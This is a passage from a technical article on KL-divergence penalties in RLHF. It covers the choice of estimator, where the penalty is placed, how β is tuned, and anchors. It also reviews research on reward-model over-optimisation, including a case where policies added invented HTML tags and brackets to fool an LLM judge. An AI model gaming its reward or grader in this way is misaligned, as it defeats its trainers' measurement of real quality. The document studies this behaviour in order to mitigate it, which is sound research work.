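All of these averages are valid only if the tokens came from the policy whose drift the code is measuring. That stops being true after PPO's first gradient step on a batch. Suppose the updates raise the policy's probability for A from 0.5 to 0.6. The true divergence rises from 0.144 to 0.274, but the batch still contains equal numbers of A and B. On those tokens k1 averages 0.123, so the drift appears to have fallen. k3 is much closer here, at 0.269, but it is also biased. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*,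 on tokens from any source other than the policy being measured, k3 still gives a non-negative divergence but estimates neither direction of the KL. Developers can avoid the problem by measuring drift before the first step on each batch, or by weighting each token by PPO's ratio.

*Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) notes that some PPO implementations also replace negative log-ratios with zero. In the two-token example, this would raise the average of k1 from 0.144 to 0.347. If the code applies the same rule to the penalty, it lowers the reward for tokens the policy has made more likely but doesn't raise it for tokens the policy has made less likely.

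The size of a logged drift figure also depends on whether it is measured per token or per response. The divergence for a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at its tokens, so 0.144 nats per token is about 11.5 nats for a response of eighty tokens.

### Putting the estimate in the reward or in the loss

Classic RLHF subtracts the estimate from the reward, as in the PPO steps described earlier. The alternative is to add it to the training loss and let the software differentiate it. GRPO, a variant of PPO without a value model, popularized this approach, usually with the k3 estimator.

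The two placements give different gradients because the divergence depends on the policy in two ways. The policy determines which tokens appear in the sample, and its probabilities also appear in the formula. For any unbiased estimator k, the gradient of the divergence therefore has two terms:

∇KL(π, ρ) = E[k ∇ln π] + E[∇k]

When the penalty is in the reward, the code treats k as a fixed number, and the policy gradient supplies only the first term of the penalty's gradient. When the penalty is in the loss, the code treats the sampled tokens as fixed and computes only the second term. Whether one term is enough depends on the estimator.

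1. With k1 in the loss, ∇k1 = ∇ln π, because the initial model is frozen. This averages zero, since probabilities always add up to 1. The penalty adds noise and does not restrain the policy at all.
2. With k1 in the reward, the missing term is the one that averages zero. The remaining term, E[ln(π/ρ) ∇ln π], is therefore the full gradient.
3. With k2 in the loss, ∇k2 = ln(π/ρ) ∇ln π, which is the same expression. So k2 gives a biased estimate of the divergence but an unbiased gradient.
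4. With k3 in the loss, ∇k3 = (1 − u) ∇ln π. Its average is −Σ ρ ∇ln π, which is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(ρ, π), instead of the reverse KL.
5. With k3 in the reward, the code supplies the full gradient minus the part in step 4, or ∇KL(π, ρ) − ∇KL(ρ, π).

The next table gives the penalty's gradient with respect to the policy's raw output for A in each case of the two-token example. Training moves against this gradient, so a positive value lowers A's probability from 0.5 towards the initial model's 0.25. The correct gradient is 0.275.

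| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.275 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.040 | 0.275 |
| k3 | 0.025 | 0.250 |

Placing k3 in the reward is worse than the table shows, because its gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose the policy's probability for A has fallen to 0.1, below the initial model's 0.25. The correct gradient is −0.099, which raises A, but k3 in the reward gives +0.051, which lowers it further. The estimate is 0.58 when the policy writes A and 0.02 when it writes B, so the penalty discourages A, which the policy already writes too rarely. In the reward, k2 has the same fault. Both k2 and k3 are positive whether a token has become more or less likely, whereas k1 is negative for tokens that have become less likely and so rewards the policy for writing them.

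Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, treat k3 in the loss as a bug too, although it does restrain the policy. They point out that the control variate can have any coefficient without biasing the estimate, and that the restraint is proportional to that coefficient. With a coefficient of zero, k3 becomes k1 and the restraint vanishes. The restraint therefore comes entirely from a term that was added to reduce noise. (They call KL(ρ, π) the reverse KL, the opposite of the usual naming.)

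When the model makes a single choice among complete responses, putting the k3 estimator in the loss leads to the same optimum as a forward KL penalty. This optimum favours rare, high-scoring responses far more than the standard one does.

### Effects on later tokens

Language models add a complication, because an early token affects what comes later. Suppose the policy and the initial model both choose A or B as the first token with equal probability. After A, the rest of the response has a divergence of 3 nats, and after B it has none. Writing A less often would reduce the drift, but a loss built from separate token estimates contains no gradient that would do this, because both models give the first token the same probability.

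Tang and Munos conclude that token-level KL losses supply at best part of the gradient for the whole response, even when the estimator at each token is correct. With k3, the sum of the tokens' forward KL gradients is not even a partial gradient of a sequence-level divergence. The earlier tokens are sampled from the policy, but for a sequence-level forward KL they would have to come from the initial model.

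With k1 in the reward, PPO handles this case automatically. The reward after the first token includes the later penalties, so A has a lower advantage than B.

### What experiments found about placement

Tang and Munos first tested the gradients on an artificial problem with 100 possible outputs, where they could compute the correct answer. When the goal was only to reduce the divergence, putting k1 in the loss increased it, probably because random updates moved the policy away from the reference. With k3 in the loss, the divergence fell, but more slowly than with the correct gradient. When they added a reward, training with the correct gradient got closer to the intended optimum as the number of samples grew, while training with k3 in the loss settled on a different policy.

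Tang and Munos then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on mathematics problems, with a reward for matching the right answer. The policies trained with k1 in the loss earned the least reward for a given amount of drift, whatever the value of β. At β = 0.001, however, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves of reward against drift. Tang and Munos suggest this was because the policy stayed so close to the initial model that the two directions of the KL were almost equal.

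The difference was much larger when the models started far apart. In a distillation test, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to match a 70-billion-parameter one by reducing the divergence on its own text. With k3 in the loss, the divergence barely fell. A correct gradient at each token reduced it, and a gradient for the whole response reduced it faster. Subtracting the average log-ratio of the other responses, or leaving out the penalties that came before each token, sped up learning further.

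Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in both placements on larger sets of tests. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Instead of PPO, they used RLOO, which replaces the value model with the average reward of the other responses to the same question. They generated five responses of up to 1,024 tokens for each question and set β to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

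| Placement | Gradient of the reverse KL | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable, and the most accurate of the four |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1, and for Qwen at some values |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable, but less accurate than k1 in the reward |

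For Qwen, the two stable placements differed most on subjects outside the training data. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward outperformed k3 in the loss, and the average relative improvements were 6% on two mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, the improvement was larger on mathematics (16%) than on the sciences (4%).

Adding an unbiased estimator to both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient. In the two-token example, the two values for k3, 0.025 and 0.250, add up to the correct 0.275. Shah and colleagues tested several combinations of estimator and placement on Qwen at β = 0.1. k1 in the reward alone did best on mathematics, and k3 in both places did best on the other subjects. Every version with an unbiased gradient beat k3 in the loss alone.

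These comparisons use the same β, but the forward and reverse KL penalties restrain the policy by different amounts at the same β. Raising β lowered accuracy with both stable placements, so part of the advantage of k1 in the reward could come from a weaker restraint. Shah and colleagues found that k3 in the loss kept the forward KL lower, while k1 in the reward produced lower entropy, but they wrote that these measurements did not directly explain the difference in accuracy. Comparing policies at equal drift, as Tang and Munos did, would separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of the penalty's strength.

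Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from responses that its older versions generated. None of the four placements gives an unbiased gradient in that setting. They trained Qwen3-4B on number puzzles at three levels of delay, with β = 0.005. Both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable where it was unstable without a penalty. The other two placements again failed. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics in the same way, k1 in the reward again gave better final results than k3 in the loss.

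None of these experiments used PPO against a preference model, but the derivation does not depend on where the reward comes from, so the classic placement, k1 in the reward, is the sensible default. Practitioners can still log k3 for its lower noise, since logging does not affect training. The settings in current software are worth checking, because Tang and Munos list TRL and Open Instruct as open-source projects whose code may contain the faulty losses. Shah and colleagues give the options that put k1 in the reward for verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL.

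### What β means

Further drift improves the training objective only while one more nat raises the average score by more than β. At the optimum, a small increase in drift therefore raises the average score at a rate of β points per nat. In the earlier three-response example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raised the average score by 1.65 points and the divergence by 2.51 nats, or 0.66 points per nat, which lies between the two values of β.

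Developers can fix the penalty's strength, β, or choose an amount of drift and let a program find the β that produces it.

### Adjusting β to reach a target

Ziegler and colleagues built a controller for β because runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended with very different divergences, which made the policies hard to compare. After each batch, it computes how far the measured drift is from the target and adjusts β by a small percentage:

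error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used a target of 6 nats for descriptive writing. Suppose the drift measured on a batch is 9 nats. The relative error is 0.5, which the limit cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the drift stays at 9 nats, β doubles in 35 batches. A run on the paper's style tasks had almost 2,000 batches, so the controller had plenty of time to adjust. The limit also keeps one noisy estimate from changing β by more than 2%.

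At the start of training the drift is zero, so the relative error is −1, which is clipped to −0.2. The controller then cuts β by 2% per batch until the drift reaches 80% of the target. If that takes 50 batches, β falls to 36% of its starting value, and the drift may overshoot the target before β recovers. Starting β near its expected final value, perhaps taken from an earlier run, reduces this swing.

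A drift target has the advantage of not depending on the scale of the preference scores. If someone doubles every score, the controller eventually doubles β and the policy ends up in the same place. But the effect of a target for the whole response depends on length. A target of ten nats allows ten times as much drift per token in a 24-token continuation as in a 240-token response. The controller also keeps lowering β until drift reaches the target, even if the last few nats hardly improve the score. With a fixed β, the policy stops drifting when further drift would increase the penalty more than the preference score.

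Ziegler's group used the controller for the style tasks and used fixed coefficients for summaries. *VinePPO* (2024) says that more recent implementations typically keep β constant. A fixed value is also easier to report because, as *Don't throw away your value model!* points out, the final value of an adaptive β is often lost after training.

### Why published values are hard to compare

Published coefficients for penalties in the reward differ by a factor of thousands, largely because the rewards have different scales. The last column of the table multiplies β by 10 nats to show the penalty for the same drift in each setting.

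| Training run | β | Scale of the score | Cost of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | 0.1 | Standard deviation of 1 over the initial model's responses | 1 standard deviation |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 0.03 | The same | 0.3 standard deviations |
| InstructGPT | 0.02 | Log-odds, shifted so that human demonstrations average zero | 0.2 in log-odds |
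| Shah and colleagues, mathematics | 0.05 to 1 | 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise | 0.5 to 10 correct answers |
| *VinePPO* | 0.0001 | 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise | 0.001 of a correct answer |

For InstructGPT, a gain of 0.2 in log-odds means that labelers choose the new response 55% of the time instead of 50%. An average improvement of that size offsets the penalty for 10 nats of drift. Converting Ziegler's coefficients into the same units would require the standard deviation of their scores before rescaling.

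Two teams can report different coefficients for the same objective if they scale the preference model's scores differently. For example, a β of 0.1 with raw scores whose standard deviation is 2 is equivalent to a β of 0.05 with those scores rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

Other implementation details also change the effective β. Averaging the penalty over tokens instead of summing it makes the same coefficient eighty times weaker for an eighty-token response. If the penalty is placed in the loss, advantage normalisation rescales the score but not the penalty. When the standard deviation of the advantages is 0.2, normalisation multiplies the reward's effect by five, so the effective β is a fifth of the stated value. The effective β also changes during training as the standard deviation changes.

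### Sweeping β

Zheng and colleagues trained policies with several values of the penalty weight β. The weaker the penalty, the higher the preference score and the further the policy moved from its starting point. Choosing β by the preference score alone would therefore favour the weakest penalty they tried, whether or not the responses had improved.

The InstructGPT sweep is more informative because human labelers rated responses from policies trained with different values of β. Training also mixed ordinary text prediction into the updates. Both β = 0 and β = 2 gave poor ratings, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02. OpenAI used 0.02. At β = 2, the penalty per nat is a hundred times as large as at 0.02, so the policy can hardly move towards the preferred responses. At β = 0, there is no penalty to keep the policy near the text on which the preference model's scores are reliable.

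*VinePPO* tried penalty coefficients of 0.1, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.0001 and settled on 0.0001. This was the lowest value tried, so the best coefficient may be lower still. The reward came from checking the answer, which is harder to exploit than a preference model, so the result gives little guidance for ordinary RLHF.

Ivison and colleagues also found that tuning β was important for performance in their PPO runs. Developers need to tune it again for a new preference model, because the new model's scores may have a different spread. Based on the published results, they can rescale the scores to a standard deviation of 1, try coefficients about three times apart, such as 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and use more than one random seed. People, or at least a judge not used in training, should then compare the resulting policies. Recording each policy's drift makes it easier to apply the result to the next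 preference model, where the same β may produce a different amount of drift.

### A fixed or a moving anchor

The penalty measures drift from a model called the anchor, which is usually the model the policy started from. In some tests for InstructGPT, OpenAI started PPO from the supervised model but measured drift from the pretrained GPT model, so the divergence was positive before the first update.

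Some developers replace the anchor during training with a recent copy of the policy. Each replacement resets the measured drift to zero, so the policy can move further from the original anchor. If training reaches the optimum before the first replacement, the new anchor is proportional to ρ × exp(r/β), where r is now the preference score. The next optimum multiplies this by exp(r/β) again, giving ρ × exp(2r/β), which is the optimum for the original anchor with half the penalty coefficient. If every round reaches its optimum, n rounds give the same policy as training to the optimum with a fixed anchor and a coefficient of β/n.

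In the three-response example with β = 1, the first round raises the probability of the excellent response from 0.01 to 0.15, and the second raises it to 0.72. The logged drifts, each measured from that round's anchor, would be 0.33 and 0.85 nats. The divergence from the initial model is 2.84 nats, far more than the sum of the two, because KL divergences do not add up like distances along a line.

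Moving the anchor gradually towards the policy has the same long-run effect as replacing it outright. Suppose each update moves the anchor's log-probabilities a tenth of the way towards the policy's, and training reaches the new optimum before the next update. Ten updates then weaken the penalty as much as one full replacement. After enough updates, nearly all the probability is on the highest-scoring responses, however large β is.

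The recent evidence for replacing the anchor comes mainly from tasks whose answers a program can check. Shah and colleagues kept the initial model as the anchor in all their experiments. This fixed anchor was enough to stabilise training in their asynchronous runs, but policies without a penalty did best in some of their other tests. Citing Bartoldson and colleagues (2025), they note that regularly resetting the anchor can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. That fits the formula, since each reset weakens the penalty. A weak penalty carries less risk when a program can check the answers, because a policy cannot raise its reward much without solving more problems.

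The case for fully replacing the anchor is weaker with a preference model, because each reset lets the policy move further from the text on which the scores are reliable. A compromise is to use a blend of the initial model and the current policy as the anchor. The 2026 version by He, Qu and colleagues earned more reward than standard PPO at equal drift. Over a long run, blending can weaken the penalty only to the initial model's share of β, whereas repeated full replacement weakens it indefinitely. Developers who replace the anchor should keep a copy of the initial model and continue to log the policy's divergence from it.

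## When the preference score rises and quality falls

A preference model learns from a limited set of comparisons, so it scores some responses too high and others too low. These errors largely cancel across randomly chosen responses. But training makes high-scoring responses more probable, including those the preference model overrates. As training continues, overrated responses can make up a growing share of the policy's output. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the preference score keeps rising after real quality has stopped rising or begun to fall.

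### How selection favours errors

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score among 1,000 responses will be about 4.6 on average, of which about 2.3 is quality and 2.3 is error. The score is then about twice the response's true quality, but the response is still far better than average.

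Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general rule for normally distributed quality and error in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The share of any gain in score that reflects a real gain in quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. Quality therefore grows more slowly than the score but never falls. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

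Quality can fall as the score rises only if the preference model's errors change as the policy changes. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the preference model may learn to reward length and keep rewarding it after extra length has stopped helping. Stiennon and colleagues measured such a bias. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter preference model scored it higher only 63% of the time. A policy trained against that model can raise its score by writing more than people want.

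### The first measurements with people

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisation policies against an early version of their preference model, each with a different penalty coefficient. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the labelers' preference for the summaries fell while the preference model predicted continued improvement, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

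One of these policies reached a divergence of 250 nats from the initial model. Summaries were supposed to be shorter than 48 tokens, so the divergence averaged more than 5 nats per token. A typical token in the policy's output was at least 150 times as probable under the policy as under the initial model.

The problem also affects scores that aren't learned, such as ROUGE, which measures wording overlap. ROUGE matched labelers' choices on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the policies trained with human feedback. Picking the best of many samples by ROUGE made quality peak sooner and at a much lower level than picking by preference score.

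### When the labels are at fault

Ziegler's summarisation policies copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The fault was in the labels rather than the preference model, although this looks like another case of over-optimisation. The labelers liked the copied summaries, so a preference model that predicted their judgements perfectly would still have rewarded copying.

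The policy copied selectively. Ziegler and colleagues found that its summaries began with the first three words of the source for 28% of Reddit posts overall, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a word such as "hi" or "so". For news articles, the figures were 78% overall and 1.4% for those that opened with a short label and a colon. This doesn't prove that the preference model had learned to recognise useless openings, because the untrained model skipped them too.

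Developers can tell the two faults apart by asking the same labelers to judge the trained policy's output. If the labelers dislike output that scores well, as in Stiennon's experiment, the preference model has failed to predict their preferences. If they like it and the researchers don't, the labels are wrong. In that case, more labels from the same people would only make the preference model match their habits more closely, and allowing less drift would only weaken the effect. Stiennon's group addressed this second fault with clearer instructions and closer supervision.

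### Measuring the rise and fall

Comparing many policies by human judgement is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a model. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter preference model as the "gold" standard and defined its score as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which they held back 10% for testing. They trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest and optimised policies against these smaller models. At every point in training, they could compute both the score the policy was maximising and the gold score.

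The gold score first rose and then fell. For PPO, this formula fitted it well:

gold score = d (α − β′ ln d), where d = √KL

The score is zero for the initial policy, and KL is the divergence from that policy. The constants α and β′ come from fitting the curve, and β′ is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

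The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at d\* = exp(α/β′ − 1), and its value there is β′d\*. If x is d divided by d\*, the gold score is x(1 − ln x) times its peak value, regardless of α and β′.

| KL divergence, relative to the best stopping point | Share of the peak gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| One half | 95% |
| The same | 100% |
| Twice | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
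| 7.4 times | 0% |

On this curve, a developer who stops at half or double the ideal divergence loses less than a tenth of the gain. A large overshoot loses much more of it, and at 7.4 times the ideal divergence the policy is no better than it was before fine-tuning.

Larger preference models had a smaller β′ and almost the same α, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, though preference models trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Using four times as much data gave a substantial improvement, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

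Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Its gold score followed d(α − β′d), with different constants. They fitted this formula to results for n up to 1,000 and correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Best-of-n needs far less divergence than PPO to reach the same score, so a safe limit on divergence for one method does not apply to the other.

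Because its labels match the standard exactly, the gold design can only reveal faults in the preference model, not labeling faults like the one behind Ziegler's copying. The gold model and the models trained to imitate it were also all GPT-3-style networks, so they may have been more alike than a preference model and a person are.

### The penalty as early stopping

Most of these runs had no drift penalty. In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient, using a policy and a preference model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given divergence from the initial model, the gold score was the same for every coefficient. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same gold-score curve, much as stopping the run early would. It also raised the preference score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores.

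Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not lead the policy to better text for the same amount of drift. A penalty is still useful because it automatically stops a run before quality peaks. They also warn that they mostly used default settings for PPO and had seen some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits each update, which slows drift from the initial model. In their runs, this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

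### Why the score rises with the square root of the divergence

The formula uses d, the square root of the KL divergence, because the preference score had grown roughly linearly with d in earlier RLHF runs. Gao's preference scores also grew roughly linearly with d at large divergences, but a straight line did not fit the full range well.

For small changes to the policy, the average preference score rises in proportion to √KL, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the initial model. The divergence is at its minimum of zero when the policy equals the initial model, so near that point it grows with the square of the change. The average score is generally not at a minimum or maximum there, so it grows in direct proportion to the change.

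If scores under the initial model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the formula for the optimal policy gives the same relation over a wider range. Multiplying that distribution by exp(r/β) raises its mean by s²/β and leaves its width unchanged. The KL divergence is s²/(2β²), so the average score rises by s√(2KL). A divergence of 10 nats raises the average score by about 4.5 standard deviations, and doubling that gain takes 40 nats.

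A steady line on this plot says nothing about quality. In Gao's experiments, the preference score kept climbing while the gold score fell.

### Can a tiny divergence hide a large error?

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, argue that the drift penalty can fail completely if the preference model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. They prove that if scores under the initial model have such a tail, policies exist with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small divergence from that model.

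The proof constructs the policy by picking a high threshold t and raising the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t. However large t is, these responses add at least about (c/t) × t = c to the average score. The divergence is about (c/t) × ln(c/(t × p)), where p is the original total probability of these responses. How the divergence changes as t rises depends on how fast ln(1/p) grows compared with t. The table below uses c = 1 and two example distributions. In the first, the probability of scoring above t is 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. In the second, it is e^(−t), which is not a heavy tail.

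| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL with the heavy tail, nats | KL with the exponential tail, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The average score rises by at least 1 point in every row. With the heavy tail, the policy can achieve this with almost no drift by writing a vastly overrated response once in a thousand attempts and behaving normally otherwise. Neither the drift penalty nor the average quality of the output would look unusual. With a normal distribution, the same strategy requires more drift as t grows, about 5 nats for t = 10 and 50 nats for t = 100.

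If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues show that quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens, provided that quality has no upper limit. The formula for the optimum makes this plausible, because the factor exp((quality + error)/β) splits into one factor for quality and one for error. The independent error therefore adds to the divergence but leaves the distribution of quality the same as it would be with a perfect score.

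To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open preference models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores on the Llama text looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. A model that wrote the best one they found 1% of the time would drift 13 nats from the original model and raise its average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it cannot rule out more exploitable ones.

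On this evidence, heavy tails do not explain the observed over-optimisation. The theorem only shows that a bad policy with a low divergence exists, not that PPO would find it. Capping the scores removes the heavy tail, and many PPO recipes already clip them. Kwa and colleagues attribute Gao's falling curves to a failure of the other assumption, independence. Responses that the preference model overrates tend to be worse than average in ways its score does not reflect.

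Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can do damage if they are larger at some levels than at others. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The preference model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but its errors on middling ones, within 1 point of the average, have a standard deviation of 2. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling responses. (The paper gives the limit of average quality as 0. Working through the densities gives 1, but either way quality stops improving.)

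*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a broader objection to the penalty. Keeping the policy near the initial model limits which policies training can choose, but training still picks the one that does best on a flawed score. The paper argues for correcting the score itself. It adds that some large reasoning runs in 2025 succeeded without a KL penalty, but its most detailed example used rule-based rewards instead of a preference model.

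### The case that the penalty still helps

Earlier experiments without a penalty produced gibberish in Ziegler's classifier task and poor human ratings in InstructGPT's sweep of β. Those results show that a penalty is better than no restraint, but not that it is better than stopping training before quality falls.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct comparison in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although they used a relative of GRPO instead of PPO. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on chat prompts against a learned preference model and stopped each run early according to its win rate during training. They also trained on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), where the reward came from either a small language model acting as judge or a rule that checked the answer. The table gives the percentage of chat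 responses that GPT-4.1-Nano preferred to a reference response, and the percentage of mathematics problems solved. The last column shows results with a penalty on the size of the gradient instead of the KL penalty.

| Task and size of policy | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Chat, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
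| Chat, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Maths with a model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Maths with a model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Maths with a rule, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Maths with a rule, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The early-stopped chat runs without the KL penalty were 4 to 9 points worse than the runs with it, though they should have done equally well if the penalty were only a form of early stopping. Some of that gap may come from tuning, since the researchers searched for the best strength of each penalty and the runs without one had no strength to tune. GPT-4.1-Nano was also both the judge and the source of the training preferences, so no independent judge confirmed the gain. Still, these runs weaken the case for treating Gao's finding as a general rule, and they fit the warning about hyperparameters.

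The mathematics results help explain why some recent projects keep the KL penalty and others drop it. When a rule checked the answers, the penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one. When the answers were graded by a judge that the policy could exploit, removing the penalty caused the larger model's accuracy to fall from 37.5% to 1.9%. The policies had learned to add unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, which caused the judge to make errors. The success of reasoning runs without a penalty is therefore poor evidence for dropping it in ordinary RLHF.

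### Stopping early and collecting new comparisons

Early stopping requires no extra training, but it needs a measure of quality that training does not target. It also does not correct the preference model's errors. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, warns that early stopping can end a run while the policy could still improve.

Having people compare the policy's new responses as it changes addresses the cause, because the preference model then learns from the kind of text it has to score. Ziegler and colleagues tested this against a preference model trained only on responses from the initial model, with 60,000 labels in each case. Labelers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. On the style tasks, which needed far fewer labels, fresh comparisons made no clear difference. The summarisation figures are somewhat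 suspect because they come from the labelers who favoured copying, but the researchers also found that the policy trained without fresh comparisons often wrote inaccurate summaries of Reddit posts.

Gao's formula predicts how much retraining could help. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and each starts with a new preference model that is as accurate as the first, the total gold score is:

k × (d/k) × (α − β′ ln(d/k)) = d (α − β′ ln d + β′ ln k)

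The extra gain is β′d ln k. At the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds would achieve 69% more than one. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it, and it depends on two assumptions. The first is that the constants stay the same from round to round, which becomes less likely as good responses get harder to tell apart. The second is that the distances covered in each round sum to the total distance. This is roughly right in the earlier three-response example with a moving anchor, where the square roots of the two rounds' divergences sum to 1.50 and the square root of the total divergence is 1.69.

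### Retraining on the old comparisons

New labels are slow and expensive to collect. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the preference model on the existing ones instead, giving more weight to the pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a pair is:

w = [π(chosen) × π(rejected)] / [ρ(chosen) × ρ(rejected)]

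Here π is the current policy and ρ is the initial model, which wrote the responses. A pair counts nine times as much if both responses have become three times as probable, and a quarter as much if both have become half as probable.

The argument for this method is that a preference model of limited capacity cannot be accurate on all text. Ordinary training fits the model to text from the initial model. Even with unlimited labels, that fit is usually not the best one for text from the current policy, so the policy gradient points in the wrong direction. Weighting improves accuracy on the current policy's text at the expense of accuracy on other text. Retraining the preference model after every policy update would take too long, so the method alternates between many policy updates and one round of retraining.

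The weights become extreme for long responses. If each of eighty tokens has become 5% more probable, the response is about 50 times as probable, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about 2,500. A few pairs would dominate training. The paper's remedy is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.1, for example, would reduce 2,500 to about 2.2. The smaller weights make training more stable but correct only part of the shift.

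Ackermann and colleagues report significantly better results than standard PPO and several other baselines on Reddit summaries and a chatbot task. The gain required no new labels, which supports the view that over-optimisation depends partly on where the preference model is accurate. But old comparisons contain little information about text that the initial model almost never produced. If the policy produces a kind of nonsense that appears in none of the pairs, reweighting them will not train the preference model to reject it.

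### Ensembles and other penalties

An ensemble consists of several preference models, trained with different random seeds or on different data. Training can use their average score, or their lowest score so that a response has to score well on all of them. An ensemble helps when one model makes an error that the others don't, but not when they all share the error, for example because every labeler favoured long answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites two studies of the method, "Reward model ensembles help mitigate overoptimization" and "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *GRPO-Guard* lists ensembles and larger preference models among the standard remedies, but notes that they require significant computation.

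The gradient penalty in the table above, by contrast, lets the policy drift but steers it away from narrow peaks in the score, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. True quality should seldom change so abruptly, so a sharp peak is more likely to be an error. The code computes the gradient, moves the parameters a small distance along it, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two shows how to reduce the gradient's size. In one set of mathematics runs by Ackermann and colleagues, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

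The gradient penalty did best in every row of that table, and its lead was larger when the preference model was weak. The theory behind it is less secure, because the proof assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, and a language model has neither. The penalty also does not protect against a broad region of text that the preference model consistently overrates. A preference model that always rewards length might have such a region.

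In the same work, replacing the anchor during training raised the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy's win rate on Reddit summaries from 62% to 78%, according to a gold preference model, and no fixed β achieved the same gold score. These resets also helped two of the three other models, by 8 and 16 points, and made almost no difference to the fourth. On chat prompts, they were about as good as a fixed anchor for the two smaller models and worse for the largest. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to the later part of each round, when the score has levelled off and the policy settles into a flatter region. By the formula for the optimal policy, resets only weaken the penalty, but they may be safer with a preference model than this suggests, as long as each round continues well past the point where the score stops rising.

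### Detecting the turn during a run

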